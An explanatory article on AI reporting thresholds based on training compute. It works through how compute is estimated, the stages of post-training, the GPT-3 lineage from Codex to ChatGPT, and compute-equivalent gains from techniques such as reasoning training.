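# AI Reporting Thresholds Based on Training Runs, and Models Modified After Training

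## What is a training compute threshold, and what happens to a model after its main training run?

A training compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model's developer has legal duties. These typically include notifying a government about the model, testing it for dangerous abilities and guarding it against theft. Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets it at 10^25, a tenth as much.

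Both numbers date from a period when developers improved their models mainly by making the first training run larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the first run and from letting models compute for longer when people use them.

### Counting operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these steps. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, the chip's rating is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler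 (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. At that speed, 10,000 A100s would take roughly a year to perform 10^26 operations. In practice they would take longer, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

Nobody has to count the steps one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give an estimate that needs only two numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable values, also called weights, that training sets) and the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should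 change to reduce the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so it adds four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives 3.14 × 10^23, using the unrounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters. The paper's count leaves out the attention operation, which relates the tokens in a passage to one another, because it typically takes less than 10% of the total compute in models like these. The omission hardly matters here, since GPT-3 falls short of the EU threshold by a factor of about 32 and of the American one by a factor of about 320.

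### From first run to released model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published what each stage of training cost. The figures below are for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, Olmo 3 32B Think.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text and gains most of its knowledge of language and the world. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a run on 5.5 trillion tokens that took about nine and a half days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. By the 6ND formula, that is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a text but unreliable at answering questions or following instructions. Many developers now add shorter runs on selected data and on long documents before the next stage. *Olmo 3* includes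 both in its pre-training time, so where pre-training ends depends partly on labelling.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with good answers. It teaches the model what an answer should look like, and can also specialise it, for instance in reading radiological images. Olmo's developers used about 22 billion tokens of worked reasoning for this stage, less than 0.5% of the amount of text used in pre-training.

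In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones those people preferred. This mostly affects how the model behaves, including its tone, its helpfulness and what it declines to do. The Olmo team instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method that needs less compute and trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

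Reasoning training is also reinforcement learning, but it uses an automatic check instead of human preferences. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code many times, a program marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Models trained this way learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts. Olmo's attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens each, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that generating them used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to the reasoning model. The paper's measurements, in GPU-hours (hours of work by a single processor), break down as follows.

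| Stage | What it mainly changes | GPU-hours | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | General knowledge, command of language | 1,050,287 | 86.3% |
| Selected data and long documents | Particular skills, use of long texts | 52,555 | 4.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Form of the answers, worked reasoning | 18,070 | 1.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | Which answers the model favours | 661 | under 0.1% |
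| Reasoning training | Working through problems at length | 95,900 | 7.9% |

The ordinary instruction-following version of the same model shares everything down to the fine-tuning row, and needed only 7,128 GPU-hours after that.

The developer then builds the model into a product, adding a chat interface, filters, web access and sometimes scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan and use tools. The developer can release the model by selling access to the product or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Developers keep updating models after release, often with more fine-tuning so that they don't have to repeat pre-training. Other people also fine-tune open-weight models into derivative models, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models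 by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

### The five elements of a reporting rule

A rule that obliges developers to report has five elements, and legislators can set each of them separately.

1. What the rule measures. In existing laws this is mostly training compute, though it could be the number of users or a score on a test. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold regimes, found none that attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs when people use it.
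2. Where the line is. Executive Order 14110 had a second, lower one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.
3. Which stages count. A rule can cover pre-training alone or add up everything before release, as the EU's does. Most estimates of training compute also leave out trial runs, and these can be large: experiments and failed runs took 82% of all the GPU-hours that went into the Olmo 3 family.
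4. What event makes the report due. It could be the plan to train, the moment the total crosses the line, the release, or a later change to the weights.
5. Who must report. The obvious candidate is the company that ran the pre-training, but somebody else may have made the version that people actually use.

The third and fourth elements have different effects, but people debating thresholds often confuse them. If a law adds up the compute of every stage but requires a report only when a developer starts a large run, a company could retrain its model substantially a year later without having to report again. A law that counts only pre-training compute but requires a report at every release would cover each new version of a model already above the threshold, however little compute the new version took.

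### Why regulators use compute

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest case for using compute as the measure. Their argument rests largely on the link between compute and capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting text, falls smoothly as training compute grows. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute and is a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Models with lower loss usually perform better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails while many people depend on it.

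Each step in that chain is only approximate. Abilities can appear abruptly while the loss declines gradually. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the ability appeared only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. How much harm an ability leads to depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler acknowledge these limitations and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

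In their view, compute is a useful measure because the better proxies are hard to use early. A developer can estimate compute before training begins because it has to plan and budget for the model's size and the amount of data in advance. A government can therefore learn about a model before it is trained and ask the company to protect the weights during the run. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and a developer can game them. Reducing compute to stay below a threshold, by contrast, generally produces a weaker model. A compute threshold also leaves most universities and start-ups out of scope because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on optimistic 2024 prices.

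They add that outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the design of its model. So far this advantage is theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on developers' own figures. None had set up an independent technical way to verify those figures or to find out whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

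Because training compute is such a crude measure, Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only as an "initial filter" to pick out the few models worth a closer look. The safeguards a developer needs should then depend on evaluations of those models. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to select the platforms that must assess their risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly treats thresholds in general as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

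This approach handles false alarms better than misses, because a dangerous model that gets past the filter never receives the closer look. When the filter flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and tests but can then show that the model is safe.

### Why count only pre-training?

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators count only pre-training compute. They cite estimates that later training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But they think counting the compute used in later training would be a mistake, because the known scaling laws describe performance as a function of pre-training compute, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and measuring the added compute is impractical.

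The argument from scaling laws has weakened since 2024, because there is now some basis for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits performance to reinforcement-learning compute with an S-shaped curve, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested such fits and found that they predict results reliably up to about twice the compute in maths, and less well in coding and planning. That is a short range compared with the eight orders of magnitude behind the pre-training laws.

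Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the two stages together, using chess because a computer can check every move. They pre-trained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the loss after pre-training predicted how well the final model played, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. This supports Heim and Koessler, because it means a regulator can still learn something about the finished model from the first run. As the compute budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning also grew, from 5% to 32% for one model size. The pre-training runs were at least 100,000 times smaller than the EU's threshold, so these percentages can't be assumed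 to hold for commercial systems.

Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Olmo 3 32B Think roughly fits this pattern, since its fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training together took about 11% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. The proportion is probably much lower in FLOP, because the processors that updated the weights during reasoning training were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts. By the 6ND formula, the 18.7 billion tokens used for those updates come to about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of 1% of the pre-training total, before adding the compute used to generate the attempts. These small proportions support leaving such stages out of the total, but they also mean that counting them would seldom push a model over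 the threshold, however much the later training had changed it.

The practical argument has held up best. Developers and their customers repeatedly fine-tune the same base model, and where the weights are public, so do strangers. If every new version required a new measurement, report and set of evaluations, each company would face a heavy burden and the law would cover far more people.

Heim and Koessler would account for later training indirectly. They recommend that regulators set the threshold with finished products such as ChatGPT in mind, and suggest that it could be lowered by a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements in technique. They also recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model before testing it, to reveal what it can do, and test again periodically and whenever the changes amount to a new model family. They expect later training to improve models steadily, but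 not enough to overtake models pre-trained with many times more compute. The objection is that a threshold based on the first training run may miss the most important changes if later training can change what a model can do using a small fraction of that run's compute.

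## How did one base model, GPT-3, give rise to so many others?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, and over the next two years its staff and customers turned it into models that wrote computer code, searched the web and followed instructions. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, comes from the same line but was made directly from a successor called GPT-3.5. OpenAI published compute figures for several of the early models, so we can work out which of them would have been reported under a rule based on training runs.

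### The 2020 training run

GPT-3 usually means the 175-billion-parameter model, but OpenAI trained eight models under that name. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists their sizes, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The second largest, with about 13 billion parameters, took 2.31 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the compute used for the largest. This difference matters because some well-known descendants came from the smaller models.

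OpenAI hoped that GPT-3 would make fine-tuning less necessary. At the time, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples to make it do a particular task well. The GPT-3 team instead used few-shot prompting, which puts a handful of worked examples in the model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with no examples and 41.5% with as many as would fit in the prompt. The team didn't fine-tune GPT-3, but called fine-tuning "a promising direction for future work".

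The cost of training GPT-3 also encouraged reuse. The team had tried to remove passages from the training data that overlapped with its tests, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model to fix this would have cost too much. A company in that position has good reason to build its next products by modifying the model it already has.

### Codex

The first major descendant was Codex, a model for writing code, introduced in July 2021. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The models still learned to predict the next token, as in pre-training, but almost all of the new training data was code.

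To measure the result, the team wrote a set of 164 programming problems, called HumanEval, by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs it against an average of 7.7 tests. An answer counts as correct only if it passes them all.

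With one attempt per problem, the 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved 0% and Codex solved 28.8%. Even a version of Codex with 300 million parameters, 40 times smaller than the GPT model, solved 13.2%. The team then fine-tuned Codex again on correct solutions from programming contests and open-source projects. This version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct solution for 77.5%.

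The score of zero understates the original model's ability. Chen and colleagues started the project partly because they had noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs from descriptions. They also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from outside OpenAI, which solved 11.4% of the problems without a separate coding stage. About 8% of its pre-training data was code, so a developer can evidently teach a model to program during pre-training or afterwards. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a GPT model gave no better final results than training on code from scratch, though it reached them faster. Codex is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-3 had a hidden ability to program, and better evidence that training on a second large set of data can give a model an ability it mostly lacked.

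That second helping was expensive. Codex trained on 100 billion tokens, so by the 6ND formula the 12-billion-parameter version needed

6 × (12 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a third of the compute used to pre-train the corresponding GPT-3 model. Chen and colleagues give a higher estimate, "a similar amount of compute" to the original run. By either estimate, Codex's share is well above 14%, the largest that Heim and Koessler knew of for a language model. But the starting model was small, so even if the extra training doubled its compute, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the compute used for the largest GPT-3 model.

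A production model related to Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. Chen and colleagues also studied whether Codex could help criminals, and concluded that it did not make malware materially easier to write but that researchers should keep checking as code models improved.

### WebGPT and customers' own versions

In December 2021 OpenAI published a version of GPT-3 that could look things up. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a text-only browser that a model operates by writing commands to run a search, follow a link or quote a passage, for example. GPT-3 hadn't been trained to use these commands, so the team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers, and used most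 of these to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer people will prefer.

The best system generated 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to pick one. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

Some of this improvement did not come from changing GPT-3's weights. In a comparison with the same fine-tuned model answering once, people preferred the 64-answer system 68% of the time. Writing 64 answers takes more inference compute, which isn't counted as training compute.

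Customers also made versions of GPT-3. OpenAI sold access to it through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers. From late 2021, customers could upload their own examples and get a fine-tuned model for their private use. No public register lists these models, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many there were or what they could do.

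The models that OpenAI named are easier to count. OpenAI announced that it would retire 12 older text-completion models in January 2024: four base models and eight tuned to follow instructions. *The GPT-3 Family*, an unofficial list, has more than 50 models, but it includes the smaller models from 2020 and several versions made for searching or comparing text.

### InstructGPT

As a base model, GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story requests, while InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in a March 2022 paper, wrote the story.

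In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors they called labellers.

1. Labellers wrote good responses to prompts, many of which had come from OpenAI's customers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. The team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model to predict the rankings.
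3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to raise the scores. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the version produced in step 1.

The team did this at three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They asked labellers to compare the models' output with GPT-3's on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. At the largest size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. When the team gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, the figure fell to 71%, so good prompting alone could close some of the gap.

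Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Pre-training the larger model took about 130 times as much compute, according to the figures in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

Customers had written most of the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage in this comparison. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and got similar results. InstructGPT might also have learned the tastes of the particular labellers who produced its training data, but labellers who had produced none of that data preferred it at about the same rate.

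A harder problem is that people can prefer a model's answers without the model being more capable. The small InstructGPT was better at giving people what they had asked for, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it knew more than a model over 100 times its size. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, although the team recovered much of the loss by mixing some pre-training data back in. Other changes were clearly improvements. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

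A regulator would have had reason to care about InstructGPT even though its exam scores were flat or slightly down, because a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. When Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. They thought its tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation.

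### Less than 2% of the compute

Ouyang and colleagues give the cost of the 175-billion-parameter version in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 of these units and reinforcement learning took 60. GPT-3's pre-training had taken 3,640. The two later stages together therefore come to

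(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

or about 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Adding them to the first run raises the total from 3.14 × 10^23 to 3.20 × 10^23, a change smaller than the likely error in many estimates of training compute. The sum leaves out the reward model, which was much smaller than the model it scored, and the work of the labellers, which doesn't show up in FLOP at all.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, tuning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones. Their result is the clearest in the GPT-3 story because labellers compared GPT-3 with a modified version of the same model. The paper also reports what the modification cost.

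### GPT-3.5, the undocumented step

The later models in the line are harder to interpret. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives their order. In 2022 OpenAI released code-davinci-002, a model for writing code, which became the base for a new series. ("Davinci" was OpenAI's product name for the largest GPT-3.) OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning to turn it into text-davinci-002, then used RLHF to produce text-davinci-003. It developed text-davinci-003 further into gpt-3.5-turbo, a version optimised for chat.

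Customers were using the GPT-3.5 models before they knew that the models formed a new series. The name became public only around the time of ChatGPT's launch, when AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had not previously announced it. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, who worked on the model, recalled that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year when ChatGPT launched.

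The amount of new pre-training that went into GPT-3.5 is unknown. According to AIwire, OpenAI described the series as trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. The web pages in GPT-3's training data date from 2016 to 2019, so GPT-3.5 must have learned from a lot of newer material. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis* presents the series as an upgrade of the original davinci model. But when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it described GPT-3.5 as the first "test run" of a training system it had rebuilt from the ground up. That sounds more like a separate large run, perhaps one that started from scratch. OpenAI did not say in these accounts how much compute the run took or whether it began with GPT-3's weights.

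This gap limits what we can conclude from the case. Some of the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and possibly a large share, comes from pre-training, so we can't credit all of it to fine-tuning that used little compute.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It had fine-tuned the model from one in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). The method was almost the same as for InstructGPT, and the main difference was the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, which it had rewritten as dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reinforcement learning.

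The people who built the model did not regard it as a great technical advance. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review that its raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of earlier models, but that it was easier to access and use. Leike agreed that it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors.

ChatGPT was new to most people. GPT-3 had been a service for developers, and for much of its early period OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list. Anyone could open ChatGPT in a web browser, type a question and ask a follow-up, without writing code or knowing how to prompt a base model. OpenAI also ran a filter to warn about or block some unsafe content.

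ChatGPT reached one million users in five days and 100 million in two months, according to Thompson's overview *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022, later updated). GPT-3 had taken up to two years to reach its first million. OpenAI introduced the conversational training and the free website on the same day, so their effects on this growth can't be separated. Pre-training can't explain the growth, though, because closely related models had been on sale for months without attracting nearly as many users.

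OpenAI's view at the time supports regulators who count only pre-training. Its GPT-4 announcement attributed the model's capabilities mainly to pre-training and reported that RLHF did not improve exam results and could lower them. Post-training made the model easier to steer, since the base model needed careful prompting even to answer a question. That was a fair description of RLHF in early 2023, before OpenAI and others began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

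### What a reporting rule would have recorded

None of the models whose compute is known would have reached either of today's main thresholds. GPT-3 fell far short of both, and InstructGPT added only 1.8% to its compute. Legislators set those thresholds with much larger models in mind, so a fairer test is a hypothetical 2020 rule with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Only the largest of the eight GPT-3 models would have exceeded it, with three times that much compute.

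The table compares two ways of applying that line. One counts each new stretch of training separately, and the other is cumulative, so a modified model's total includes the compute used to train its base. The entries for WebGPT and for customers' versions are based on the assumption that fine-tuning was a small part of the total, as it was for InstructGPT.

| Model | Date | What was new | New training above 10^23? | Cumulative total above 10^23? |
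|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2020 | Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Codex, 12 billion | July 2021 | 100 billion tokens of code | No | No |
| WebGPT, 175 billion | December 2021 | Demonstrations of web browsing | No | Yes |
| Customers' versions | From late 2021 | Customers' own examples | No | Only if based on the largest GPT-3 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | March 2022 | Demonstrations and RLHF | No | Yes |
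| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | March 2022 | Demonstrations and RLHF | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 base model | Early 2022 | Newer text and code | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Conversations and RLHF | Probably not | Unknown |

If the rule required developers to report each training run above the threshold when they started it, OpenAI would have reported GPT-3 in 2020 but none of the models tuned from it. It might also have had to report GPT-3.5, if that run was large enough. That report would have been valuable because the government would have learned of the new base model months before the public knew its name.

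Cumulative counting would have changed this outcome only if the rule also required a report when a model was released or its weights were changed. OpenAI would then have had to report the large InstructGPT, and WebGPT too if the rule covered research models. On a strict reading, the company would also have had to report every private version that a customer made from the largest GPT-3, including those that only sorted emails.

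Even that stricter rule doesn't cover Codex, the descendant with the most obvious new ability, because OpenAI built it on a smaller model. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would have covered Codex, but also two of the smaller GPT-3 models and T5-11B, an earlier Google model that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Deciding who should report would have been fairly easy, since OpenAI did all of this training on machines it controlled. The only awkward case is customers' versions, where the customer chose the examples and the purpose, while OpenAI did the computing and kept the weights. A law could reasonably have required either of them to report. With an open-weight model, the original developer might never learn that a modified version existed.

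A rule could also have measured something other than compute. A coding test would have identified Codex in 2021, but benchmarks would have given little warning of ChatGPT, whose scores had barely changed. Counting users would have flagged ChatGPT within weeks but missed Codex's new ability.

Heim and Koessler advise evaluators to fine-tune a model before testing it, which would have worked better for some of GPT-3's descendants than for others. Evaluators could have imitated InstructGPT with about 2% of GPT-3's training compute, if they had the labellers. Training the 175-billion-parameter model on as much code as Codex received would have taken about 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute used in the original run, and evaluators would also have had to think of trying it.

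## How much does post-training add, and does it create new abilities?

Codex scored 28.8% on a coding test where its starting model scored 0%, and labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Both modifications clearly worked, but the two figures have no common unit, so we can't tell which mattered more or how either compares with training a larger model. Researchers get round this by converting improvements into compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement without it:

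gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute that an unmodified model would need to match the improved one. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and improved by a technique with a gain of 5 performs like a model trained with 5 × 4 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the technique takes 1% of the original compute, the total used is 4.04 × 10^25 FLOP. If the reporting threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have nothing to report, although the model performs like one trained with twice that amount.

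### The first systematic estimate

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) made the first systematic estimate of the gains from techniques applied after training. In principle, the method is to test a model trained with compute C, test it again with a technique added, estimate how much training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the improved score, and divide that estimate by C.

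They took their data from published papers instead of running experiments. The papers rarely contained enough for the third step, so they often settled for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was more than 20.

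| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on harder maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
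| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80 times higher |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. When a technique required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues define post-training broadly, so their survey includes prompting and scaffolding, which don't change the model's weights and use compute only when someone runs the model.

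A gain applies only to the test used to measure it. In the same survey, InstructGPT has a gain above 3,900 for following instructions and none on many standard language tests. Extra pre-training, by contrast, tends to help with nearly everything. The calculation can also produce very large gains. For the cleaned scientific papers, a simple trend line gives a gain of 1,700 on one maths test, and 1.2 million if the model answers each question repeatedly and its most common answer is used. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these results implausible. They had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the whole set gave a fair idea of the typical benefit. They left open whether the gains grow or shrink in larger models, and how far they add up when a developer combines several techniques.

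### How reasoning training works

The 2023 survey does not cover the most important technique developed since, which is training models to reason at length. OpenAI released a preview of the first such model, o1, in September 2024. These models practise on problems whose answers a program can check, and each round of training goes roughly as follows.

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight, and the program gives each one a score of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't mark the working.
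2. The training software compares each score with the group's average. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below.
3. The software adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the above-average attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. It then repeats the process with new problems, often for thousands of steps.

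Researchers call this method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and most of the experiments discussed below used it. If all eight attempts fail, none of them is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model must therefore already solve a problem occasionally for training on it to help.

Attempts in which the model checks its work tend to earn more reward, so the model learns to check more often and reason at greater length without being told to. In an experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average response to a competition problem grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. The word "Wait", which often comes just before a correction, went from 0.3 uses per response to 5.7.

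### Scores before and after

The clearest public example of how much post-training can add is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the model scored 10% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, at the start of this training and 71% after 8,000 steps. The training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

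DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, also went through supervised fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and everything afterwards about 7 × 10^23. The total of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP is less than half of the EU's threshold.

OpenAI has published less about o1. Epoch AI's best guess is that the company started from GPT-4o and that reasoning training added less than 10% to GPT-4o's training compute. From GPT-4o to o1, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest section of a standard set of competition maths problems rose from 50% to 95%.

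Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) converts such results into compute-equivalent gains. It fits a curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate is about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A similar comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a central estimate of about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. This comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

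Only part of this gain comes from changed weights. Reasoning models also generate far more text before they answer, which takes more compute with every use. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, each accounts for about a threefold improvement in a tenfold gain. Even the threefold gain from training isn't due purely to training, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off still generates two to three times as much text as its predecessor.

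The improvement is broad but uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed almost no improvement. Reasoning models were much better at competition maths, but barely better at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Reasoning training requires answers that are easy to check, and most benchmarks have such answers, so the average across benchmarks probably overstates the improvement in everyday work.

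OpenAI may have made large gains without a new base model. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip and AI analysis firm SemiAnalysis, says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the GPT-4o base, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person takes. In METR results compiled by Epoch AI, this rises from 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 39 for o1, 91 for o3 and 137 for GPT-5. If SemiAnalysis is right about the base, post-training and longer thinking together produced this fifteenfold increase. However, Epoch AI thinks o3 may well have started from the newer GPT-4.1, in which case some of the increase came from pre-training.

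### A growing share of the compute

Reasoning training at first added little to a model's total training compute, but in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, reasoning would soon account for most of the training compute of leading models.

The newer figures vary widely. Morrison and colleagues put reinforcement learning at about 1.4 million GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 project as a whole, or 17% of the total, not counting data generated in advance. That is about twice its share of the final runs of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They expect the share to rise because models that use tools produce much longer attempts.

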